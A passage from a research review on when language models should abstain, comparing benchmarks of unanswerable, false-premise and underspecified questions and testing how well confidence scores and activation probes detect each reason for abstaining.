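Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms are still useful, for example when choosing training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defends the split as practical, because ambiguity calls for clarification and a missing fact calls for retrieval or deferral. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer "data uncertainty" for ambiguous or incomplete questions and "model uncertainty" for answerable questions that a given model fails. Model uncertainty is close to a failure of K. Both schemes distinguish asking the user from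 consulting a source, but neither treats correcting a false premise as a separate response.

### Answering the wrong question

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) propose a single explanation for failures to abstain. They suggest that a model first interprets the user's question and then answers its own interpretation, which may be a different question. If the user's question lacks details, the model may have added its own. If it contains a false premise, the model may have replaced that premise with one it can work with. If the question has no known answer, the model may have imagined that the user meant something else.

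Their method, Trace Inversion, has three steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about the question.
2. The same model receives only that reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to answer.
3. Three tests compare the reconstruction with the original, and the system abstains if most of them find a mismatch.

The tests are a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, a yes-or-no judgment by the model, and a separate model that checks whether the original question supports the reconstruction.

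In one example, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The answer is not in the text. The model reconstructed the question as who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which invites a guess based on stereotypes. Comparing the two questions shows both the error and how it arose.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine datasets and scored whether each system abstained when its answer would be wrong and answered when it would be right. The Trace Inversion method beat all five other methods in 33 of the 36 model-dataset combinations. Its average score for each model was between 70% and 76%, compared with 52% to 65% for the best competitor. It also lost less accuracy on datasets that included unanswerable questions, dropping about 3 to 7 percentage points compared with an average of 14 to 20 for the other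 methods.

These are strong results for deciding whether to abstain, but they do not establish that every failure has the same cause. A model that gets the date of Curie's thesis defence wrong may have understood the question. If its reasoning discusses the defence and ends with the wrong day, the reconstructed question should match the original. The same can happen if the model accepts the premise that Curie won the Peace Prize and reasons about when she won it. The method may still catch some of these errors because poor reasoning is harder to turn back into the original question, but the explanation would then be poor reasoning rather than misinterpretation.

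Within this method, the best comparison test also depended on the kind of problem. Similarity in meaning worked best in mathematics and general knowledge, where it scored 84.2%, above the 80.7% for all three tests combined. Gourabathina and colleagues explain that it readily detects invented details, such as a missing number filled in by the model, but overlooks small changes in intent like the one in the cab question. The separate checking model did best on the datasets about bias and misinformation.

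The reason for abstaining matters more in choosing a reply than in deciding whether to abstain. Trace Inversion outputs only a decision to answer or abstain, and the system cannot determine from that alone whether to search, correct the user or ask for a detail. The question it reconstructs could sometimes help with that choice. If the reconstruction specifies the country of Georgia when the user wrote only "Georgia", the system could ask which Georgia the user meant. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test this use.

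## How datasets put different reasons under one label

Many tests of abstention label each question either "answer" or "abstain". The label doesn't record why a direct answer would be wrong, so a single score can combine questions with missing text, questions with false premises and questions that nobody can answer.

### Twenty datasets in one benchmark

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions in total. They reviewed 82 candidate datasets and kept 17 in which abstaining was the right response to at least some questions. They made the other three from existing math and science tests by deleting everything in a problem before its final question. In one example, the model is asked how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground, but is no longer told the ladder's length.

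The questions fall into six scenarios. The last column of the table gives the recall of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Recall is the share of questions labelled "abstain" on which the model abstained.

| Scenario | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 0.79 |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 0.53 |
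| Stale | What is the current audience score of a TV show's latest season? | 0.95 |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | 0.73 |
| Underspecified context | What does the university hold every February? (The passage lists events in other months.) | 0.69 |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 0.82 |

The other models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, larger Llama models, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, all now old. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 0.71, followed by GPT-4o at 0.69. The same Qwen model with further training in long reasoning, s1.1 32B, averaged 0.43.

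Recall varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect on one collection of known unknowns to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. The averages also depend much more on underspecified context than on false premises, because 12 of the benchmark's 30 collections, counting subsets separately, belong to the first category and only four to the second.

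Even the score for one scenario can combine different reasons to abstain. The "underspecified context" scenario includes SQuAD 2.0, where the passage lacks the answer, and the shortened math problems, which are ill-posed. The "answer unknown" scenario includes requests that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as translating an audio file. Someone with the file could translate it, so this is a limit of the system rather than of human knowledge.

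No scenario in AbstentionBench covers an ordinary, unchanging fact that a particular model lacks, such as the date of Marie Curie's thesis defence. Stale questions come closest, but their labels are the same for every model. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current events, and labelled a question "abstain" if its answer had changed. A model whose training data ended in 2023 would also lack answers that changed between then and October 2024, but it is still supposed to answer those questions. High recall on AbstentionBench is therefore weak evidence that a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

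### What the judge accepts

Another copy of Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each response is an abstention. On a sample that Kirichenko and colleagues labelled by hand, this judge was right 88% of the time and detected 83% of the abstentions. Its prompt includes the dataset's label for the question, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Including the label could make the judge more likely to count a borderline response as an abstention when the label calls for one.

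For questions with false premises, the judge's instructions give a model the same credit for a plain refusal as for a correction. In their example, "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", the model can either reply that it cannot help or point out that leopards don't have wings.

The score therefore measures whether the model withheld a direct answer, but not whether it identified the reason to do so. A stricter test is possible for questions from FalseQA, one of the 20 datasets, because it includes an explanation of each false premise, which a judge could compare with the model's reply.

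### Different reasons inside one dataset

AbstentionBench labels all of SQuAD 2.0 "underspecified context", but missing information accounts for only some of its unanswerable questions. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) classifies the 230 unanswerable questions attached to 50 random SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs, as well as 73 questions from QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which the person asking could not see the text.

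| Type | Example | Could another text answer it? | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | A nonsensical mixture of terms from a passage about computational complexity | No | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| False premise | When is the correlation positive? (The passage calls it strictly negative.) | Not if the passage is right | 21.3% | 0% |
| Topic error | How many earthquakes occur in California? (The passage is about Southern California.) | Yes | 13.5% | 16.4% |
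| Missing information | What is the record high in January? (The passage covers temperature extremes but omits it.) | Yes | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Content negation | Who didn't cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire? | Sometimes | 16.1% | 0% |
| Answerable after all | (labelling mistakes) | Not needed | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Searching for another text makes sense for topic errors and missing information, which make up about 30% of the SQuAD 2.0 sample and 88% of the QuAC sample. It would not help with an entity salad, because no text can answer a question that makes no sense. Both datasets label these different mixtures "unanswerable", so a model could do well on one and badly on the other even if it handles each type the same way in both.

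Yatskar counts a premise as false if it contradicts the passage, whether or not it is false in the world. A premise that contradicts an accurate, current passage is usually false in the world too. But if someone asks about one of Vietnam's new provinces and the system retrieves a page from before the 2025 reform, the question's premise may contradict the page and still be true. A system that has learned to treat every such conflict as the user's mistake would wrongly correct the user.

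Natural Questions mixes reasons in a different way, because its questions are real searches. Of the 450 unanswerable items that Asai and Choi classified, 25% were simple factual questions paired with a page that didn't contain the answer. Another 20% needed a longer explanation than any one paragraph gave, and 6% needed facts from several places. In 8%, the page contained the answer but the annotators missed it. Most of the rest were badly formed, and a few had false premises. Asai and Choi found the answer on a website outside Wikipedia for about three quarters of the factual questions with the wrong page, so a wider search would have helped.

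The types also differ in difficulty. A question-answering system failed to recognize 7% of the badly formed questions as unanswerable, compared with 24% of the factual questions paired with the wrong page. It also lost credit on 49% of the items that annotators had mislabelled as unanswerable, sometimes because it had found the correct answer. For instance, a system that named Vivica A. Fox when asked who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* would be right but lose credit.

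Researchers disagree about which Natural Questions items count as unanswerable. For nearly 15% of the questions, annotators found a paragraph with the answer but no short phrase that stated it. Asai and Choi treat these as answerable. Abdumalikov and colleagues describe them as part of the unanswerable group and object that this group mixes questions that lack relevant text with questions whose answers are hard to state briefly.

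### Answerable questions without the evidence

A dataset can also label a question answerable when its passage doesn't support the answer. This often happens with distant supervision, where the dataset's builders pair questions with texts by assuming that a text containing the words of the answer also supports it, usually without having a person check. For example, a passage about a physics conference in Warsaw could be treated as evidence for Marie Curie's birthplace.

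Kamath and colleagues found such cases in TriviaQA while studying a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether another model's answer is right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on examples from SQuAD and NewsQA, then read 100 of its 1,000 most underconfident errors on TriviaQA. In these errors, the system abstained although its answer would have been marked correct.

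In 25% of these cases, the paragraph contained too little evidence to answer the question, so the low confidence was reasonable and a system limited to the supplied text should have abstained. The scoring still counted the abstention as an error because the answer matched the key. Other cases were hard for the system because they required linking a name or pronoun to a distant mention or to the article's title (45%) or contained unusual phrases, such as "said bye bye" for "banned" (16%).

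Low confidence was often reasonable on HotpotQA as well. In 65% of the sampled abstentions there, the correct answer was the only phrase in the passage that could plausibly fit the question, so the model could have picked it by elimination without reasoning through the facts.

The answer key also made the system look overconfident when it wasn't. Among 100 confident answers on TriviaQA that were marked wrong, 62% were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the expected wording. All these samples came from the most extreme errors, so the percentages don't apply to the datasets as a whole. But an abstention can be counted as an error because the label is wrong.

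### When wording gives the label away

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the SelfAware dataset to test whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they objected that SQuAD 2.0's questions could become answerable with more text, so they collected 2,858 questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable.

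In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, 27 were subjective, 25 lacked a scientific consensus, 23 were philosophical, 15 asked for speculation about the future, and 10 were math problems with too many variables. Kirichenko and colleagues left SelfAware out of AbstentionBench because it has no labels for these types.

The 2,337 answerable questions came from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Yin and colleagues chose ones that resembled the unanswerable questions in meaning, but these were factual questions written for reading tests and quizzes, while the unanswerable ones were largely open-ended questions from the web, such as "Are we alone in the universe?"

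A simple classifier can use this difference. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained one on the words in SelfAware's questions, ignoring their order, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, reached 0.94 using word counts that give less weight to common words. They also reached 0.94 on Known Unknown Questions (KUQ), a similarly built dataset that supplies five of AbstentionBench's subsets.

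A classifier trained on either dataset also worked on the other, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. But both datasets have the same flaw, so the classifier may only have learned to distinguish discussion questions from trivia. Its performance on the second dataset is therefore weaker evidence than usual that it learned something general.

Matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, as in SUM and MuSiQue, remove the clue. The word-count classifier scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. The SUM score is probably so low because two questions in a pair, with nearly the same words but opposite labels, can be split between the training and test data.

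### What this does to claims of self-knowledge

GPT-4 scored 75.5% on SelfAware, and two human volunteers scored 84.9%. Yin and colleagues interpreted these scores as measures of self-knowledge, but a word counter can separate the two groups of questions without access to GPT-4 or its knowledge. High accuracy on SelfAware therefore doesn't show that a model has consulted its own knowledge.

The same caution applies to probes. In Wagner's tests of five models, probes on the models' activations separated SelfAware's two groups with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. On CREPE, where questions with and without false premises come from the same Reddit forum, the word classifier fell to 0.59 and the probes fell to 0.69 to 0.73. CREPE differs from SelfAware in task as well as source, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

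The probes detect more than individual words. They still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware after Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict. But what remained could include a question's style or genre, which word counts capture only partly. The researchers conclude that a fair test needs answerable and unanswerable questions with matched wording.

SelfAware's labels depend only on the question, as Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. This is a more basic problem, and matched wording would not solve it. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is unanswerable whether the respondent is a small model, a large model or a person. A model can recognize this through reading comprehension, which is useful, without knowing which facts it lacks.

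A related problem is that many of the "answerable" questions were out-of-knowledge for the models tested. Yin and colleagues considered it plausible that models could answer them, because the answers are in Wikipedia. But GPT-4 got only about 43% right, and the five smaller models in Wagner's study got 28% to 42%.

SelfAware's scoring penalizes a model for admitting this. Its F1 score here treats abstention as the thing to detect:

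F1 = 2 × correct abstentions / (2 × correct abstentions + unwanted abstentions + missed abstentions).

Suppose a model can correctly answer 43% of the answerable questions and abstains on exactly the questions it can't. It abstains on all 1,032 unanswerable questions and roughly 1,340 answerable ones, so its F1 is 2,064 / (2,064 + 1,340), or about 61%. GPT-4 scored higher with less accurate abstention, because the scoring favors a confident wrong answer to an answerable question over an honest "I don't know".

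Labels based on a particular model's right and wrong answers avoid this, but their questions can still contain clues. Seo and colleagues give three examples:

- If a model is good at science and poor at history, a detector can predict its errors from the subject.
- A yes-or-no question is easier to get right by guessing than an open one, so the format is informative too.
- An answer key may list only one of several correct answers. If it gives only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for instance, a model that correctly names another of his fields appears not to know.

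One proposed method estimates how accurate a detector would be using only information about the question, then subtracts that from its full accuracy. The remainder estimates how much the detector gained from information about the model. A rough version of this subtraction, using Wagner's word classifier as the baseline, leaves 0.10 to 0.12 of the probes' AUROC on SelfAware. That remainder can't be credited to self-knowledge, because the labels would be the same for any model. It more likely comes from features of the question that the word classifier misses.

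## What confidence scores and internal states reveal about each reason

In selective prediction, the operator sets one threshold on one score, whatever the reason for abstaining. The argument against doing this with answer-confidence runs as follows:

1. An operator wants to withhold wrong answers to sound questions, and also direct answers to questions that have none or whose passage supports none.
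2. A threshold withholds the answers with the lowest scores. It can remove both kinds of bad answer and keep the right answers only if the score ranks both kinds below the right answers.
3. Answer-confidence ranks wrong answers to sound questions below right answers reasonably well.
4. It doesn't reliably do the same for answers to unanswerable and false-premise questions.
5. Any threshold on answer-confidence will therefore either let many of those answers through or withhold many right ones.

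The description of thresholds is true by definition, and few operators would dispute the goal, so the argument depends on how confidence ranks answers, which researchers can measure. Its conclusion applies only to answer-confidence. A different score, or one that combined several kinds of information, might rank all the answers correctly, though it still wouldn't determine which reply the system should give.

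### BERT and SQuAD 2.0

Kamath and colleagues ran an early test of whether a system that detects its own errors can also detect unanswerable questions. They used BERT's confidence in its answer and the output of their calibrator, which predicts whether that answer is right.

They first tested whether training on unanswerable questions helps a model abstain when its answer would be wrong. They trained one version of BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and another on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset not used in training. All were answerable, so the only reason to abstain was that the model would answer incorrectly. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve as a percentage, where lower is better.

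| Score | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrator | 18.47 | 18.38 |
| Answer-confidence | 20.54 | 20.81 |

The extra training made almost no difference, although the score could have improved a lot. A perfect ranking of the SQuAD 1.1 model's answers would have scored 9.64.

Kamath and colleagues then tried the reverse, using the scores to find unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They labelled a question unanswerable if its score fell below a threshold, which they chose to give the best result. Even then, exact match was only 54.0% with the calibrator and 53.1% with answer confidence, while a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9%.

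BERT's design helps explain this, because the model divided its probability among the phrases in the passage, with no option for "none of these". Its confidence in a phrase therefore measured only how well that phrase fitted compared with the others. When asked for the name of the whale treaty, for example, it could have given the Bald Eagle Protection Act a high probability because nothing else in the passage fitted better.

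Language models can assign probability to any reply, including "the text does not say", so the result might not carry over to them.

### Entropy and hedging in Llama 2

In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) compared two scores on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The first, semantic entropy, measures how widely several sampled answers spread across groups, where each group contains answers that mean the same thing. The second is the number of hedge words in a reply, such as "perhaps" and "maybe".

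For models tuned with human feedback, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for hedge words. Withholding the most uncertain quarter of answers on TriviaQA raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%. But hedge words were the useful signal for unanswerable questions in SelfAware, detecting about half of them.

This is early evidence that different reasons for abstaining need different scores. However, a model might well use "perhaps" when answering one of SelfAware's open-ended questions even if it had no information about whether the question has a settled answer.

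### Right, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner measured both properties on the same questions, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models received 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware and answered each in a few words. Wagner measured each model's confidence by the average log-probability of the words in its answer and by its uncertainty about the first word. Wagner also recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

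For a fair comparison, Wagner trained the same kind of simple classifier on the confidence measures and on the activations. Each classifier predicted either whether an answer to an answerable question was correct or whether a question was answerable. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Source and target | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
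| Confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Activations, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Activations, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Confidence was much worse than activations at detecting answerability in every model. The samples were small, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval was 0.59 to 0.76 for confidence and 0.97 to 1.00 for activations.

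The average scores of three groups of questions show the pattern more directly. These scores are for Gemma 2 2B, measured in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Group | Confidence | Answerability score from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions, but it hardly distinguishes the last two groups from each other. Telling all three apart also requires the answerability score, which separates unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When the two scores are plotted against each other, the three groups form an L shape. The other four models gave a similar pattern.

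To check whether the answerability classifier grouped right and wrong answers together only because they had the same label in training, Wagner retrained it without any wrongly answered questions. It still separated those questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

The low AUROCs for confidence and answerability partly reflect how often the models were wrong. Answerable questions are a mixture of ones the model gets right and ones it gets wrong. If a is the share it gets right, then for any fixed score

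AUROC(answerable vs unanswerable) = a · AUROC(right vs unanswerable) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong vs unanswerable).

Suppose a model's confidence is higher on a question it answers correctly than on an unanswerable one 75% of the time, and higher on a question it answers wrongly than on an unanswerable one half the time. Its AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions will be about 0.59 if it gets 35% of the answerable questions right, and 0.70 if it gets 80% right. Wagner's models got only 28% to 42% right.

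A confidence threshold may therefore still work when the AUROC for answerability is low. An operator who wants to withhold wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions needs both to score below right answers, and on SelfAware they did on average. Right answers scored 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations above answers to unanswerable questions, depending on the model. The scores still overlapped considerably. With thresholds tuned to the same error limits, confidence alone kept fewer right answers than a policy that also used the activations in all five models.

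### False premises in CREPE

The wording of SelfAware's questions often reveals the label, so Wagner repeated the comparison on CREPE, using 500 questions with false premises and 500 without. Wagner also asked the models about the questions or their own answers, scoring the probability of a "yes" or "no". The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Method | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
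| Classifier trained on confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether its answer is right | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | not tested | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On CREPE, the models' confidence in their short answers distinguished questions with false premises from sound ones only about as well as guessing, since they were about equally confident on both. Their activations separated the two groups better. A simpler probe, which used only the difference between the groups' average activations, did somewhat better, at 0.74 to 0.78.

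CREPE's questions call for long explanations, so Wagner couldn't mark the short answers as right or wrong. If the models answered many of the questions without false premises badly, this would have lowered the AUROC for confidence, as it did on SelfAware. The result is therefore strong evidence that confidence doesn't identify false premises, but weaker evidence about how many right answers a confidence threshold would reject.

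Confidence scores can be used to detect some false premises. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about invented countries and well-known real ones, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. The invented names apparently lowered the model's confidence. The question about Marie Curie's Peace Prize lacks that clue because Curie and the prize are both familiar, and only the connection between them is false.

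### Confident errors on sound questions

On average, models are less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, but there are important exceptions. Cheang and colleagues found that models were as confident in wrong answers associated with the subject, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, as they were in correct ones.

Wagner found that output uncertainty was similarly poor at identifying items about obscure countries. The known items paired a well-known country with a correct or incorrect capital, language or currency, and the unknown items used less prominent countries such as Nauru and Comoros. In tests of two small models, activations separated unknown items from the rest with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with only 0.42 to 0.55 for output uncertainty. Each test had just 28 or 59 groups of items. Wagner also classified countries as unknown based on their prominence, so the models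 may have learned some of the facts.

Wagner calculated confidence from a single answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests sampling several answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but models often repeated the same misconception in all five samples.

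Training a model to abstain creates another problem for these scores, because the model may then give "I don't know" a very high probability. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy cannot distinguish these refusals from confident correct answers. A researcher who used low confidence to find gaps in such a model's knowledge would miss the questions it had learned to decline.

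### Asking the model directly

Asking a model directly about a problem with a question may reveal it even when the model's ordinary answer-confidence does not. On SelfAware, asking each model whether it could answer correctly worked well for Gemma 2 2B (AUROC 0.88) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.81), but poorly for the three Qwen models (0.59 to 0.66). On CREPE, asking whether a question had a false premise gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 for four of the five models. The fifth, Qwen2.5 3B, classified nearly every question as having no false premise and scored 0.43.

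A model can seem unable to make a distinction because it strongly favours one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters could judge if a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half of the 1,200 problems. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time, but a probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

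Most of this information was also in the model's output. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but the margin was smaller when the conclusion was invalid, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a larger margin before accepting "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.98 for the margin and 0.99 for the probe.

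Villuri and colleagues studied logic rather than abstention, but their result suggests it is fairer to compare a probe with the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", as Wagner did. Comparing it with only the model's final answer can exaggerate how much information is hidden.

Probes then seem to have only a modest advantage over the best direct question on CREPE. In the four models where asking about the premise worked best, the trained probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.08 higher, and the simpler probe's was 0.08 to 0.13 higher. Qwen2.5 7B also shows the same kind of lean as the logic model. On average, it gave sound questions a 0.93 probability of being sound and false-premise questions 0.84, a difference that a plain "yes" or "no" would mostly hide.

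These models are also small by current standards. Larger ones may judge their own limits better, and Wagner does not extend the conclusions to them. Direct questions did not become consistently more effective between 2 and 14 billion parameters, but two of the three largest models were Qwen models, so the effects of size and model family are hard to separate. The full comparison is difficult to repeat on leading commercial models because outside researchers generally cannot read their activations.

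### Missing text inside the model

Probes that detect different reasons for abstaining may all rely on the same information. Researchers test this by training a probe on one dataset and using it unchanged on another. Success suggests that the model represents something the two datasets share, though this may only be a similar style of question.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether models' internal states show that a question can't be answered from the passage provided. It tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. The models answered most of the unanswerable questions, but probes, each trained on the activations from only 800 examples, detected such questions with F1 scores of 75.5% to 90.4%. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others,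 though somewhat less well.

Changing the prompt brought out much of this ability without probes. When Slobodkin and colleagues mentioned in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable, Flan-T5's detection score on Natural Questions rose from 5.7% to 85.6%. But across models and datasets, the hint lowered F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average. The models had detected more unanswerable questions than their answers showed, partly because the original prompt didn't give abstaining as an option.

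To test whether a model used the information the probe detected, the researchers removed that information from the activations of another model, Flan-UL2. The model's score for detecting unanswerable questions in SQuAD fell from 50.1% to 31.2%. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the removal somewhat impaired the model in general. The larger drop on unanswerable questions still suggests the model was using the information.

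*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* uses a simpler probe that transfers better. Like the probe by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, it uses the direction between two average activations, in this case one for answerable questions and one for unanswerable questions. The method calculates this direction at many places in the model, then adds each direction to the activations to see which most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

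In tests of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four passage datasets, a trained classifier detected slightly more unanswerable questions than the direction did when tested on the dataset it was trained on. On new datasets, the classifier's detection rate dropped by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The classifier probably relied more on features specific to its training questions.

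The same directions also worked to some extent on questions without passages. After the researchers reset the threshold for each new dataset, F1 was 71% to 79% on SelfAware but only 59% to 62% on CREPE.

These directions may partly capture a general tendency to abstain. Adding the direction at high strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered those rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction therefore affects whether a model abstains, but strengthening it does not limit abstention to unanswerable questions.

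### Transfer between reasons

Kamiński and colleagues compared three reasons for abstaining in six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used two datasets for each reason:

- For mathematical problems with missing or contradictory conditions, they used SUM and UMWP, a set of word problems.
- For passages without the answer, they used SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.
- For known unknowns, they used SelfAware and Known Unknown Questions.

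Probes transferred well between datasets about the same reason, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematical datasets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage datasets. A classifier that used only the words did worse than the probes on both kinds of dataset, so these are the most reliable of the transfer results.

Probes transferred erratically between different reasons. Between the mathematical datasets and SQuAD 2.0, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 with activations from one set of layers. Adding two more datasets changed the choice of layer in half the models, and the range widened to 0.38 to 0.94. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank the questions the wrong way round. The same two reasons could therefore appear closely related or unrelated depending on the layer.

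Known unknowns at first seemed to be a separate case, because probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, which is close to chance. But those probes may have learned to recognise discussion questions, which would not help with mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues therefore repeated the test after removing the word cues from the activations.

| Model | SelfAware probe on SUM | After removing word cues |
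|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Transfer improved in every model and became fairly good in three. For those three at least, the wording of SelfAware had hidden something that known unknowns share with faulty mathematical problems.

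Two other comparisons by Kamiński and colleagues also left open whether models represent known unknowns separately. With word cues removed, probes trained on one dataset of known unknowns transferred better to another such dataset than to mathematics in only four of the six models, and in one of those four the difference was just 0.02. The researchers also compared the activation directions that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. In all six models, the direction for known unknowns was farther from the directions for mathematics and passages than those two were from each other. But when they adjusted for activations that tend to vary together, this difference disappeared in three models and reversed in the other three.

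Their comparison did not include false premises. The best evidence on those comes from Wagner, whose probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, nearly as high as those trained on CREPE. Because the two datasets differ in style, this suggests some shared information about questions that have no direct answer. However, directions learned from passages had weak F1 scores on CREPE, which suggests that the overlap is limited.

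Out-of-knowledge questions separate more clearly from unanswerable ones. On SelfAware, Wagner's answerability probes placed questions the model got wrong close to those it got right. A probe that reliably detects missing text may therefore give little warning that the model lacks a fact. Information about correctness may itself take several forms, since *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several different directions that predict whether an answer will be correct.

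### Detecting a problem and declining to answer

A model may contain information that a question has no answer and still answer it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied this in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They used problems that break a formal rule, such as computing cot(−540°), which is undefined but which one model gave as 0.

For each model, Du and Hu found a direction that separated impossible problems from similar possible ones before the model began to answer, with an average AUROC of 0.94. The cosine between this direction and the one associated with refusing harmful requests averaged 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The mechanism for refusing harmful requests therefore made little use of the information that a problem was impossible.

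That figure depends on measuring the angle after removing the variation that answerable problems share, such as topic and format. Without this step, the average cosine was 0.24, and one case reached 0.78. They argue that most of the additional similarity comes from shared features of the prompts.

In several models, pushing the activations along the impossibility direction made the model more likely to object to a problem, and pushing them the opposite way made it less likely. In the strongest cases, the share of replies that changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than with a random direction. The effect was clearest in Mistral 7B. Language models helped label the replies. These results suggest that the information can influence behaviour, although it often doesn't.

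These results extend the probe evidence to much larger models than Wagner's. But Du and Hu kept formally impossible problems separate from missing text and false premises because the datasets and effects differed. A direction found using impossible problems, such as those with undefined cotangents, may not help with false premises, such as the question about Curie's Peace Prize.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) appears to suggest the opposite. It found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds have much in common. Son, Kim and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt called for a refusal because its subject was fictional or unsupported, and another because the request was harmful or sensitive. The other two were matching prompts that a model should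 answer.

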